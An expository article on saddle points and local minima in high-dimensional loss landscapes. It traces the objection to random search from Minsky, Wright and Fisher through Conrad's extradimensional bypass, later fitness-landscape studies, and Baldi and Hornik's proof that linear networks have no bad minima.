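# Saddle points in high-dimensional loss landscapes and the local-minimum objection to random search

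## Minima, saddle points and the objection to random search

In neural network training, a saddle point is a setting of the network's parameters where the error has zero slope, but some small changes increase it and others reduce it. At a local minimum, no small change reduces the error. The simplest way to train a network is to change the parameters at random, keep the changes that help, and repeat. An old objection is that this search stops at the first local minimum it reaches, however poor, because nothing nearby is better. One reply is that a network with many more parameters than its task needs has few such minima, since most of the points that resemble them are saddle points, where some small change still reduces the error. Evolutionary theory has its own version of this reply, which the theorist Michael Conrad named the extradimensional bypass.

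### The loss landscape

A neural network is made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total to get its output. Once the connections between neurons are fixed, the weights (counting the constants as weights) determine what the network computes. Training searches for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. It tries to minimize the loss, a number that measures the mismatch, commonly the average squared difference between the outputs and the right answers.

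Every setting of a network's weights has a loss, which can be treated as a height. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define the loss landscape as the graph of this height over the space of all weight settings, which has one dimension per weight. Even a small network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of twenty neurons and a single output has 20 × 11 + 21 = 241 weights, counting biases, so its landscape lies over a space of 241 dimensions, too many to picture.

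The gradient at a point is the list of slopes, one for each weight. A critical point is a setting of the weights where every slope is zero. Whether it is a minimum depends on how the loss curves around it. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. With n weights, the Hessian has n eigenvalues, each belonging to one of n perpendicular directions. The loss curves upwards along a direction if its eigenvalue is positive and downwards if it is negative. The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian at that point.

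Two functions of two weights illustrate a minimum and a saddle point. The loss x² + y² has slopes 2x and 2y, which are both zero only at the origin, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 2 everywhere. The origin has index 0 and is a minimum, so every step away from it raises the loss. The loss x² − y² also has its only critical point at the origin, but its eigenvalues there are 2 and −2. A step of 0.1 from the origin raises the loss by 0.01 along the x axis and lowers it by 0.01 along the y axis. The origin is therefore a saddle point of index 1, and the y axis is its escape direction, a direction of negative curvature. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) uses x² − y² as its toy example of a saddle that a slight nudge is enough to leave.

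If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero at a critical point, their signs determine its type: all positive means a local minimum, all negative a local maximum, and a mixture a saddle point. If an eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian may not be enough to determine the type. The functions x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the origin is a minimum of the first function and a saddle point of the second. Researchers therefore distinguish strict saddles, whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, from non-strict ones such as the origin of x² − y⁴. The distinction matters in practice, since a step of 0.01 from the origin along the y axis lowers x² − y² by 0.0001 but x² − y⁴ by only 0.00000001. Even a strict saddle can have very slight negative curvature, so *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015), which proves that gradient descent with noise can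 get past strict saddles, uses a stronger condition that sets a minimum size for the negative eigenvalue.

A local minimum, a point with no lower point nearby, is bad only if its loss is above the lowest possible. For example, the curve x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 + 2, with a single weight x, dips to 0.49 near x = −1.06 and to 1.48 near x = 0.93, with a hump of height 2.03 in between. The objection to random search is about traps like the dip on the right.

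### Kinds of random search

Random search is a loose name for several methods, and the objection does not apply equally to all of them. Blind sampling draws complete settings of the weights at random, measures the loss of each, and keeps the best. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so the method cannot get stuck. However, the number of draws it needs can grow exponentially with the number of weights. If a good setting required every weight to fall in the right tenth of its range, one draw in 100 would succeed with two weights, one in 10²⁰ with twenty, and one in 10²⁴¹ with the 241 weights of the toy network. This example understates the chances for a network with spare weights, which has many good settings.

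Local random search keeps a current set of weights, makes small random changes to it, and uses only the resulting loss values to decide where to move. In the simplest form, accept-if-better, the search makes one change, measures the loss, and keeps the change only if the loss is lower. On an ordinary slope, about half of all sufficiently small changes lower the loss, whatever the number of weights, because a small patch of a smooth landscape is nearly a tilted plane. At a local minimum, no sufficiently small change lowers the loss. On the curve with two dips, a search that has stopped at x = 0.93 rejects every step shorter than 1.34, because a jump must go left and be at least that long to clear the hump and reach a lower loss.

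An evolution strategy is a local random search that tries many small random changes from the same position and averages them, weighted by their results, into one step. Changes that lowered the loss count for more, so the step goes roughly downhill. An evolution strategy will also get stuck in a local minimum that is wide compared with the changes.

### Minsky's false peaks and mesas

The local-minimum objection applies to local search, and it was already familiar when Marvin Minsky surveyed the field in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Minsky began with exhaustive search, which has the same weakness as blind sampling. Trying every possibility eventually solves any well-defined problem, but chess involves about 10¹²⁰ choices of move, too many for a computer made of every particle in the galaxy. Being able to tell which of two trials is better does not help unless the search also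 has some structure that ties similar trials together, so that a good result can guide the next attempt.

When success varies smoothly with numerical settings, hill-climbing can exploit that structure. Minsky imagined a black box with adjustable inputs and one output to be maximized, so his peaks correspond to minima of a loss. The method explores around its current position, moves in the direction of steepest ascent, and repeats until the output stops improving. It can estimate the slope for one input at a time, or jitter all the inputs at once and correlate each input's jitter with the output. The second approach is very close to an evolution strategy. Minsky thought the great virtue of hill-climbing was that the effort of finding the uphill direction grows, in a sense, only linearly with the number of inputs.

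He then stated the objection that a climber which reaches an unsatisfactory local peak stays there unless something forces it to try larger steps. People often supposed, he wrote, that these false peaks were "the chief obstacle to machine learning by this method". He agreed that they could be troublesome, but thought that for really difficult problems the deeper trouble was usually "finding any significant peak at all". This was because the known measures of success showed what he called the mesa phenomenon, in which a small change in a setting made either no difference to performance or a very large one. On such flat ground a search by small steps wanders and gains no information from its trials, while steps large enough to be useful are too large for hill-climbing.

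Saddle points address the worry about false peaks but not the one about mesas. A saddle point has a direction in which the loss falls, but on a perfectly flat stretch no small change affects the loss. The loss of a network built from smooth neurons seldom has the sheer cliffs of Minsky's mesas, but it can have plateaus, nearly flat regions where progress is so slow that an observer may mistake them for minima.

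### The same objection to gradient descent

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which computes the gradient and moves every weight a little way downhill. It needs no trials to find a direction, but it uses only local information, as random search does. At a local minimum the gradient is zero and the weights stop moving. Gradient descent can even stop where a random search would not. If it starts exactly on the x axis of x² − y², it moves to the saddle point at the origin and stays there, because the slope along y is zero everywhere on that axis. A random search would escape, because half of all small random steps from the origin lead downhill.

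The worry about local minima grew when researchers began to train networks with hidden neurons, those that lie between the inputs and the outputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained why in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985). For a network of linear neurons with no hidden ones, the error surface is a bowl with a single minimum, so gradient descent is sure to find the best weights. But such a network cannot compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Hidden neurons make that task possible, but the error surface is no longer a simple bowl and gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the best weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had an efficient way to compute the gradient for hidden neurons, now known as back-propagation, but they had to deal with what they called the "apparently fatal problem" of local minima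 before anyone would trust it. Long afterwards, a comment on a web forum, from an account in the name of Minsky, still listed getting stuck on local peaks among the faults of back-propagation, on the ground that it is essentially gradient climbing.

### The reply in three claims

The saddle-point reply to the local-minimum objection is often stated as a single claim, that in many dimensions there is always a way down. It combines three claims, any of which could be false while the other two are true.

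In their textbook, Petersen and Zech state that critical points with a large loss are typically saddle points and those with a small loss are minima, a result they say rests on "quite strong assumptions". Local minima still exist in this picture, but they lie near the bottom of the landscape, where stopping at one does little harm. Thierry-Mieg (2018) gives the popular counting argument in *Connections between physics, mathematics and deep learning*. At a critical point each of D directions may curve up or down, which makes 2ᴰ combinations, and only the one in which every direction curves up is a minimum. That is one combination in 1,024 for ten directions and about one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Treating these fractions as probabilities assumes that each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the other directions and of the height of the loss, which the definition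 of a network does not guarantee.

A network is over-parameterised if it has more weights than its task needs, and one claim is that the surplus weights open downhill paths out of poor minima. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made this point in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), where they argued that extra connections add dimensions to weight space and that these dimensions provide paths around the barriers that had closed off a poor minimum. But extra dimensions do not always provide a way down. With y fixed at zero, both x² − y² and x² + y² reduce to x², which has a minimum at zero. When y can vary, that point becomes a saddle of x² − y² but remains a minimum of x² + y². An added weight helps only if the loss falls somewhere along the new dimension, so the claim needs a reason why redundant weights should add directions in which the loss falls, as well as more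 dimensions. The claim also implies that a network with barely enough weights for its task may keep its bad minima.

A random search can escape saddle points. The usual reason, given by Petersen and Zech, is that if the updates contain some randomness, a step in the right direction will eventually come. Whether the search escapes in practice depends on how long this takes. At the saddle point of x² − y², half of all directions lead down. But if there is only one falling direction among thousands of equally curved rising ones, almost every random step leads up, and a search limited to a certain number of trials may halt there just as it would at a minimum.

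## 1931 to 1990: Conrad's extradimensional bypass in evolution

Evolution by natural selection is a local random search. Mutations change an organism's genes at random, and selection keeps the changes that help it reproduce. Biologists therefore met the local-minimum objection decades before anyone trained a neural network, and they also came up with the saddle-point reply. In their version, the height of the landscape is fitness, a measure of reproductive success, so the search climbs and can get stuck on a low peak.

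### Wright's peaks and Fisher's saddles

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. It assigns a height to every genotype, or possible combination of an organism's genes. Wright expected the landscape to be rugged because he thought a gene that helps in one combination often harms in another. Krug and Oros (2023), in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, quote his remark that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while valleys cut it off from countless higher ones. He put the number of gene combinations at about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and the number of peaks at about 10⁸⁰⁰. Wright saw the problem of evolution as how a species gets from lower peaks to higher ones, and he proposed that in a small population, chance differences in who reproduces can carry the group down into a valley and across it.

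The English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher doubted that there were so many peaks. In a 1931 letter to Wright, quoted in William Provine's biography of Wright, he gave an early form of the counting argument. Maxima and minima alternate along a smooth curve of one variable, so half of its critical points are maxima, and Fisher supposed that each further variable would halve that share. With n genes, he guessed, only about 2⁻ⁿ of the critical points would be stable against every kind of displacement, and any new mutation would have an even chance of destroying that stability. Nearly all the rest would be saddle points, from which selection could continue uphill.

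Fisher's figure is exact for some functions. The sum cos x₁ + cos x₂ + … + cos xₙ has a critical point wherever every variable is a multiple of π, and one in 2ⁿ of these points is a maximum, where every variable is an even multiple of π. The variables in this sum do not interact, so each behaves like a separate coin toss. Genes do interact, and from 2007 onwards physicists used the eigenvalues of random matrices instead of independent coin tosses. Wright accepted part of Fisher's point, replying that more dimensions gave a greater chance of a continuously upward path from one point to another.

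Fisher's argument concerns smooth functions. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017), which treats the dispute in passing, objects that it ignores the discrete nature of genotypes. A gene sequence changes one letter at a time, so it has neighbouring sequences instead of slopes. In *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, Pahujani and Krug (2025) work out the simplest discrete case, the House of Cards model, which gives every genotype an independent random fitness. A sequence with L sites and a possible letters at each has (a − 1)L neighbours one mutation away. By symmetry, its chance of being fitter than all of them is 1/((a − 1)L + 1). With 100 sites and two letters, one genotype in 101 is a peak on average, so the 2¹⁰⁰ genotypes (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) include about 1.3 × 10²⁸ peaks. As the sequence gets longer, the share of genotypes that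 are peaks falls, as Fisher expected, but the number of peaks grows exponentially, as Wright expected.

The share is far larger than Fisher's 2⁻¹⁰⁰ because a genotype's chance of being a peak depends on its fitness. A genotype of median fitness beats each neighbour with probability one half, and so beats all 100 with Fisher's probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A genotype in the 99th percentile beats all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Peaks therefore crowd near the top of the fitness range, which resembles the claim that minima of a network's loss lie near the bottom. But a typical peak in this landscape still has about 10²⁸ fitter genotypes elsewhere. *Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations* (2020) draws a similar lesson from random smooth functions, which have many local maxima and many more saddle points. An evolving population probably still ends at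 a local maximum and not at the global one, so an abundance of saddle points does not by itself rule out traps.

### Waiting for several mutations at once

Wright and Fisher had disagreed about what fitness landscapes are like. Michael Conrad, of the computer science department at Wayne State University in Detroit, asked instead which kinds of organism have landscapes that evolution can climb. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs by mutation and selection), notes that Conrad wrote in 1988 of redundancy opening up "extradimensional bypasses to higher adaptive peaks" and credited the idea to his own 1979 work. Conrad gave the fullest statement of the idea in *The geometry of evolution* (1990).

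The argument starts with a waiting time. Suppose that a population sits on one peak and that n particular mutations would take it to a higher one. If every intermediate form is unfit, all n mutations have to occur in the same individual at once. Each has probability p, so together they have probability pⁿ, and a population of size A makes about A attempts in each generation. The expected wait is roughly

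T ≈ 1/(A pⁿ).

If instead each mutation is acceptable by itself, the population can take them one after another. Each step takes about 1/(A′p) generations, where A′ is the smallest size that the population falls to on the way, so the whole journey takes

T′ < n/(A′p).

Conrad used p = 10⁻¹⁰, one error in ten billion copied letters. For a population that stays at 100 million, a double mutation takes about 10¹² generations, compared with at most 200 for the same two mutations in single steps. A triple mutation takes about 10²² generations, compared with 300. Each extra mutation that must happen at the same time multiplies the wait by ten billion, while each extra single step adds only 100 generations. He concluded that evolution is feasible in historical time only if paths of single steps connect the peaks.

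He checked several possible ways around this conclusion. Long genomes undergo other mutations at the same time, some of them harmful, and a new form needs time to spread, but neither fact changes the conclusion much. A stretch of noncoding DNA can collect the required mutations one by one without reducing fitness, but the rest of the stretch drifts into something useless before the last one occurs. Duplicating a gene or exchanging whole blocks of DNA can change many letters in a single event, but that event has to be acceptable by itself.

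A related calculation applies to local random search on a network's weights. Each trial changes many weights at once, so simultaneous change is no added difficulty. But if no part of a combination of changes lowers the loss without the others, one trial must still get all the relevant changes right.

### The added dimension

Two peaks with a deep valley between them may no longer be separate if the landscape gains a dimension. Conrad observed that such points are peaks in most dimensions but have an upward path through one or a few others, so they were never true peaks. He called the upward path an extradimensional bypass.

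His paper illustrates the idea with drawings, but a formula makes it easier to check. Take again the curve with two dips, x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 + 2, and its trap at x = 0.93. The following loss has a second weight, y, and is identical to the curve when y = 0:

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² + x/2 + 1.

At x = 0.93, y = 0, both slopes are still zero. The curvature along x is still about 6.4, but the curvature along y is about −0.54, so the trap has become a saddle point. A valley leads away from it around a circle of radius roughly 1. Along the valley, the loss falls continuously from 1.48 at the old trap to 1.00 halfway round, at x = 0 and y = 1, and then to 0.49 at the lowest point, near x = −1.06 and y = 0. The hump at height 2.03 is still there, but the search can now go around it. About 18% of tiny random steps from the saddle point lower the loss, so the search can find the way fairly easily.

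The bypass exists because the two weights interact, so that moving along y removes the penalty for passing through x = 0. An added dimension may not interact with the old ones in this way, so Conrad needed a reason to expect that new dimensions would.

### May's condition: complexity also destroys the peaks

He based this on the stability of organisms. An organism is a dynamical system of interacting parts that has to return to its normal state after a disturbance. It must therefore sit in a basin of attraction, a region of its possible states from which it always returns to the same condition. Because a fit genotype needs a stable organism, Conrad matched each peak on the fitness landscape with a basin. A leak in the wall of a basin, through which the system could slide into a different condition, corresponds to an upward path between two peaks.

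Leaks become more likely as a system becomes more complex. Gardner and Ashby had noticed this in 1970, and the ecologist Robert May worked out the condition in 1972 for model ecosystems with random interactions. Let m be the number of components, C the probability that any two of them interact, and s the typical strength of an interaction, on a scale where a component left alone returns to rest at rate 1. The system is almost certainly unstable if

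s(mC)^½ > 1,

and for large m the change from stable to unstable is abrupt. The square root appears because the effects of many random interactions partly cancel, so their combined effect grows more slowly than their number. If half of all pairs interact with strength 0.1, a random system can have about 200 components before it loses its stability. With strength 0.01 it can have about 20,000.

This condition both supports and threatens the bypass. Extra components make it more likely that some direction leads out of a basin, which evolution needs. But an organism whose basin has such an exit is liable to fall apart, and then it has no fitness. Conrad described instability as permissive for evolution and prohibitive for fitness. Adding dimensions at random would open paths between the peaks by destroying the peaks, and the species would decline into extinction or some simpler form.

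Network training has no exact counterpart to this danger. The weights of an ordinary network do not have to hold each other in place, and a bad trial wastes only the time taken to measure its loss. Still, the argument shows that Conrad did not think a large number of dimensions was enough.

### Redundancy and weak interactions

Conrad thought an organism could escape the dilemma if its parts were slightly unstable when a mutation altered its genes, so that it could change, but stable when its surroundings or its own chemistry fluctuated, so that it could survive. He thought structures with many redundant components connected by many weak interactions were best able to combine these properties.

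Redundant components do nearly the same job, so losing one makes little difference. May's condition does not apply to them because it assumes random connections. Adding redundant components can therefore make a system more stable even as it adds dimensions. It also spreads the effect of a mutation over more elements, so the organism changes gradually instead of abruptly. Gradual changes create climbable paths because similar structures tend to have similar fitness. Weak interactions also make changes more gradual, since one weak link among many can break with little effect, while breaking a strong link drastically changes the relation between two parts. In May's formula, a small s also allows a large m and a large C. Conrad added a combinatorial argument that the number of possible wirings is greatest when about half of all possible interactions are present, so an organism with many components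 and many possible variations has to keep most of its interactions weak.

Proteins were Conrad's clearest example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, largely through weak bonds between the amino acids, and its function depends on the exact shape of a small active site. Conrad compared the folded chain to a mattress. The more springs a mattress has, the less the comfortable part changes when one spring breaks. In the same way, extra amino acids with extra weak bonds absorb part of the effect of a mutation, so swapping one amino acid for a larger one moves the active site only slightly. Each extra amino acid can also mutate, so it adds a dimension as well as buffering. A mutation that would have ruined a short protein changes a longer one only slightly, and a series of such changes may lead to a better form. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is neuron splitting,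 which replaces one neuron with two copies that divide its output weight between them.

Conrad also thought that grouping components into compartments, which interact mainly within themselves, would limit the damage done by any one change. Later work on model landscapes suggests that compartments also have a drawback. In the NK model, each site in a sequence makes a random contribution to fitness that depends on its own letter and on those of K other sites. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* compares ways of arranging those dependencies. Sites grouped into separate blocks give the most peaks, while in a strongly hierarchical arrangement the number of peaks stays finite however long the sequence grows. The organisation of interactions matters as well as their number, which agrees with Conrad's general position but not with all of his advice.

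### Why Conrad thought programs could not evolve

Conrad used computer programs as his example of a structure unsuited to evolution. He called them "notoriously fragile", because a random change to a line of code hardly ever leaves a working program. Their landscape has isolated peaks separated by deep, wide gorges, and he judged that evolving programs by variation and selection was unworkable. He traced the fragility to the way engineers build computers. In a programmable machine, each component must do exactly what a short manual specifies, no matter how many other components there are, so it can interact with only a limited number of them. In an organism built from many weak interactions, the number of influences on each part grows with the size of the whole, and no short manual could describe the organism.

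Conrad made an exception for programs built from independent rules, which can gain or lose rules one at a time, and allowed that a change to a program's numerical parameters might be acceptable. The second exception matters for neural networks because their weights are numerical parameters. A small change to one weight leaves the sequence of calculations intact and shifts the result slightly. Conrad similarly described genes as knobs that adjust a developmental process. The paper does not discuss training neural networks, but by its reasoning their weights are much closer to genes than to lines of code.

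Langdon was unimpressed by the 1988 chapter's treatment of evolution because he thought its mutation rates were wrong and it left out neutral mutations and gene duplications. The 1990 paper discusses both. It describes neutral mutations, which do not affect fitness, as a condition for selection to work well, since a well-buffered organism is bound to have many of them.

### Hitchhiking

Orthodox Darwinists objected to the proposal that organisms evolve the ability to evolve. Selection favours what benefits an individual now, they argued, and a redundancy that might help its descendants reach a better peak could be a burden today. Conrad replied that some redundancies also benefit the individual, because the same spare parts that absorb mutations stabilise the body. Others, he argued, could spread by hitchhiking. When buffering makes an improvement possible in one individual, the buffering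 spreads through the population along with the improvement.

He estimated how much faster this route would be. Suppose that a gap of two simultaneous mutations isolates a population on its peak. It can wait for the double mutation, which takes about 1/(A p²). Or it can first acquire m mutations that add buffering, and then v mutations that each raise fitness along the newly opened path. The time for the second route is

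T′ < (v + m)/(A′p).

The detour is faster than the double mutation by a factor of about 1/p, or 10¹⁰, divided by the number of mutations it needs and reduced further by any fall in the population. With eight buffering mutations, two beneficial ones and a constant population of 100 million, the detour takes at most 1,000 generations, while the double mutation takes 10¹². The detour would still be faster if it needed thousands of mutations.

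The calculation shows how much a bypass helps if one exists within reach. It does not estimate how often eight buffering mutations, or any other number, would open a path, and the formula assumes that each mutation survives long enough for the next to arrive. If buffering reduces fitness, the group that carries it may be small, which would make A′ small too. Conrad's argument that bypasses are common relies on May's condition and on examples such as proteins, so it needs support from studies that have added dimensions or counted paths and checked the result.

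### Walking robots and crystals

Josh Bongard and Chandana Paul, then at the University of Zürich, tested the idea on simulated robots in *Making Evolution an Offer It Can't Refuse* (2001). They evolved a two-legged walker in a physics simulator. The robot had a waist, two jointed legs and six motors, and a neural network with 60 weights controlled it. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 300 weight settings for 300 generations. In each generation it preserved the best 150 and produced the rest by recombining survivors or by copying one and replacing about five of its values, on average, with random ones. The score was the distance the robot walked north within 2,000 time steps, and a trial ended early if the robot jumped, collapsed or twisted too far.

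In one comparison, 30 runs evolved only the 60 weights, and another 30 also evolved three body measurements, the thicknesses of the lower legs, upper legs and waist. The 63-dimensional search space contains the 60-dimensional one and is harder to cover by blind sampling. Yet the runs with 63 values reached higher scores on average, and fewer failed to improve at all. Bongard and Paul suggested that changes in body shape created ridges between peaks that had been separate in the smaller space.

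They had some evidence against the alternative explanation that evolution had simply found a better body. The best robots at the end of the runs had centres of mass spread fairly evenly between 0.52 and 0.57 of their height, within an available range of only 0.49 to 0.59. But they did not trace a path between two peaks, and their one detailed example is ambiguous. In that example, a robot that scored 15.03 produced a child that scored 23.17. The child had eight mutations, one of which thickened the lower legs. When they removed that mutation, the child still scored 20.87. The changes to the network therefore produced 5.84 of the gain of 8.14 without any new dimension, and the change to the body added the other 2.30.

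Their other comparison did not support the bypass. They attached blocks of extra mass to the robots and repeated the experiment. Twenty runs evolved only the 60 weights, and 20 also evolved eight values for the size and position of the blocks. Only two runs in each group produced a steady walk. Bongard and Paul suspected that the landscape with the blocks was more rugged to begin with, and that the smoothing from the eight extra dimensions did not make up for the larger space to search. The two experiments differ in several ways, so they cannot establish which explanation is correct, but they show that adding dimensions can help a search or leave it no better off.

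Chris Pickard's *Hyperspatial optimization of structures* (2019) applied the idea more directly, to predicting the structures of crystals and clusters of atoms. A common method places the atoms at random and moves them downhill in energy until they settle, but many attempts end in poor local minima where atoms block each other's way. Pickard started the atoms in a space with more than three dimensions, where they could go around each other, and added a growing energy penalty that gradually pushed them back into three. On clusters, compounds and networks of covalent bonds, the random search typically found low-energy structures about a hundred times faster, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. The extra dimensions only provided a way round and were gone by the end, so the result is clearer evidence for a bypass than the robots gave. However, only the starting positions were random,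 and the atoms then followed the slope of the energy downhill, so the speed-up does not show that a search by random small steps would find the way round as efficiently.

### Modelled and mapped genotype landscapes

The House of Cards model separates dimension from redundancy, because it can have any number of dimensions but has no redundancy. In this model, fitnesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two genotypes that differ at l sites are joined by l! paths, one for each order of making the l changes. If the two genotypes differ in fitness by β, a given path climbs at every step only if all l − 1 intermediate fitnesses lie between those of the two ends, which has probability βˡ⁻¹, and are in increasing order, which then has probability 1/(l − 1)!. The expected number of climbing paths is therefore lβˡ⁻¹, as Krug and Oros show. For β = 0.9 this is 3.9 paths at a distance of 10 sites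 and 0.003 at a distance of 100. The increase in the number of paths does not make up for the difficulty of climbing all the way along any one of them.

Longer routes, which change a site and later change it back, help considerably. For these routes, Krug and Oros find a threshold for β below which climbing paths almost certainly do not exist. By their formula, the threshold is about 0.72 when two genotypes have many two-letter sites and differ at half of them, as a typical genotype and the best one do. A typical genotype can therefore have a climbing path to the summit only if its fitness is in the lowest 28% or so. Even then, a population that takes the first improvement it finds will usually stop at one of the many other peaks.

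*The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable* (Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert, 2022) examines landscapes in which many gene sequences produce the same phenotype, the physical form that selection acts on. It models RNA folding, protein folding and the assembly of protein complexes. The models give each phenotype a random fitness, so the only order in the landscape comes from the many sequences that share a form. From almost any phenotype, a population could reach the fittest one without ever losing fitness, because it could drift among equivalent sequences until it was one mutation away from a fitter phenotype. This is the best support for Conrad's emphasis on redundancy, since random fitness without redundancy produces the countless traps that Wright described.

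Andreas Wagner, an evolutionary biologist who credits Conrad with the bypass, found similar networks in models of metabolism. *High-Dimensional Adaptive Landscapes Facilitate Evolutionary Innovation* describes an organism's metabolism as a list of more than 5,000 known chemical reactions with a 1 beside each reaction it can carry out, which gives about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible metabolisms. A computer can work out which foods each one could live on. Wagner and his colleagues took random walks through this space, adding or removing one reaction at a time and accepting only steps that preserved the ability to live on the same foods. Two metabolisms with identical abilities could share fewer than a quarter of their reactions, and metabolisms at different points on a walk had neighbors with different new abilities. These routes are level, so a search that requires an improvement at every step could not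 use them. This is a reason for a random search to accept changes that leave the loss unchanged.

Results from laboratory maps of real genes are more mixed. For *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor, Escudero and Wagner edited nine positions in the gene for an enzyme of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and measured how well more than 260,000 of the variants grew in the presence of an antibiotic that attacks the enzyme. They found 514 peaks. Four letters at nine positions make 262,144 combinations, and a House of Cards landscape of that size would have about 9,400 peaks, so the real landscape is much smoother than a random one, though still rugged. Many paths of increasing fitness led to its highest peaks. Other maps are less encouraging. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* maps the short stretches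 of DNA that three regulatory proteins bind to. The researchers simulated 1,000 climbs from each of 15,000 starting sequences. For 23% to 29% of the starting sequences, depending on the protein, at least one climb reached a high peak, and in one of the three landscapes only about 10% of all climbs did. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* reports that, for another such protein, some high peaks can be reached from as many as 52.5% of the 15,673 variants and others from only one.

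Whether evolution appears to be stuck can also depend on which trait is used to measure fitness. The Omicron variant of the virus that causes COVID-19 differs from the original strain by 15 mutations in the part of its spike protein that researchers mapped, which could have arisen in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, different orders. Pahujani and Krug report that none of these orders strengthens the protein's binding to human cells at every step. Omicron evolved anyway, and the researchers who made the map concluded that it spread by evading immunity, so binding strength was the wrong measure of fitness. Conrad had likened the fitness landscape to a trampoline, because it changes shape as the environment changes and as organisms move over it. A network's loss landscape on a fixed set of examples does not change, so a search that is stuck there cannot rely on such changes to escape.

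### Kaznatcheev's objection: the climb itself may be too long

All these studies examine whether an upward path exists, on the assumption that a search following one will arrive in reasonable time. Artem Kaznatcheev disputed this assumption in *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), arguing that on some landscapes a population may be unable to reach even a local peak in a feasible time, although it can improve at every step.

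A small example shows how a climb can be so long. Sequences of three sites with two possible letters each can be ranked from worst to best in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each differs from the next by a single mutation, so every sequence except the last has a fitter neighbour, and the landscape has only one peak. A climber who always takes the smallest available improvement visits all eight sequences. The same construction works for any number of sites, and with 50 it gives a climb of about 10¹⁵ steps. A climber who takes the largest improvement instead reaches the peak in one step, because 100 is also one mutation away from 000. Kaznatcheev showed that some other landscapes with a single peak have no such shortcut. On these, a population adopting one beneficial mutation at a time needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of sites, whichever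 ones it adopts. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly, unless a widely held conjecture in the theory of computation is false.

Kaznatcheev proved that these worst cases exist, but how common they are in nature is an open question. They show that a bypass can exist and still be too long to follow, a distinction that the bypass argument misses. Conrad's formula for single steps, n/(A′p), gives a small value because he assumed that n, the number of steps, is small. A bypass that needs 10¹⁵ steps would leave a population, or a random search on a network's weights, as stuck as a valley it cannot cross.

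## 1989: Baldi and Hornik prove that linear networks have no bad minima

Conrad gave reasons to expect bypasses in redundant structures, but he did not prove that any particular landscape had them. Many neural network simulations in the 1980s suggested that gradient descent seldom suffered from bad local minima, but no mathematical result explained why. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, supplied one for networks of linear neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs without applying a non-linear function. They proved that when such a network has one hidden layer, every critical point above the lowest loss is a saddle point, so the network has no bad minima.

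A linear network can compute only linear functions, which a single layer of weights could also compute. Its loss is still not convex in the weights, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

### The theorem

The network has n inputs, p hidden neurons and n outputs, with p no larger than n. It turns an input x into ABx, where the matrix B holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons and the matrix A holds those from the hidden neurons to the outputs. The loss E(A, B) is the sum, over all training examples, of the squared distance between ABx and the target y.

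For any fixed A, finding the best B is a linear regression, whose loss surface has no separate dips. The same is true of A for any fixed B. The whole problem is less simple, and Baldi and Lu (2011), in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders*, list the belief that it is equally simple among the common misconceptions. The narrow hidden layer limits AB to matrices of rank p or less, and the average of two such matrices may have a higher rank. For example, a network with one hidden neuron can pass on its first input alone or its second alone, but not half of each as separate outputs.

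The theorem compares the network with the best linear regression that has no such bottleneck. Let Σ_xx be the sum of xxᵀ over the examples, and define Σ_yx, Σ_xy and Σ_yy in the same way. The matrix

Σ = Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xy

then describes how the predictions of that regression vary. Its eigenvectors are n perpendicular directions in the space of outputs, and each eigenvalue is the total squared size of the predictions along its direction. Baldi and Hornik assumed that the eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λₙ are all different and positive, which is almost always true of real data.

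Choose any p of the n eigenvectors and make them the columns of a matrix U. Two matrices A and B of full rank p form a critical point exactly when, for some such choice and some invertible p × p matrix C,

A = UC and B = C⁻¹Uᵀ Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹.

A network at such a point computes the full regression and discards the part of the answer that lies outside the p chosen directions. Its loss is

E = tr Σ_yy − (the sum of the p chosen eigenvalues).

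The trace tr Σ_yy is the total squared size of the targets, which is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. The loss is therefore lowest when the network uses the directions with the p largest eigenvalues, and Baldi and Hornik showed that every other choice gives a saddle point. With ten inputs and three hidden neurons, there are 120 ways to choose three directions. One gives the minimum and the other 119 give saddle points. A network whose matrices have lost rank can also be at a critical point that uses two directions, one or none. This adds 56 choices, all of which give saddle points.

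To prove that a wrong choice gives a saddle point, they tilted the network towards a better direction. If the choice is wrong, the network uses some direction uⱼ while a direction uₖ with a larger eigenvalue goes unused. Replace uⱼ with a mixture of uⱼ and a small amount ε of uₖ, rescaled to length 1. The loss then falls by

ε²(λₖ − λⱼ)/(1 + ε²),

which is positive however small ε is, so there are lower points arbitrarily close by.

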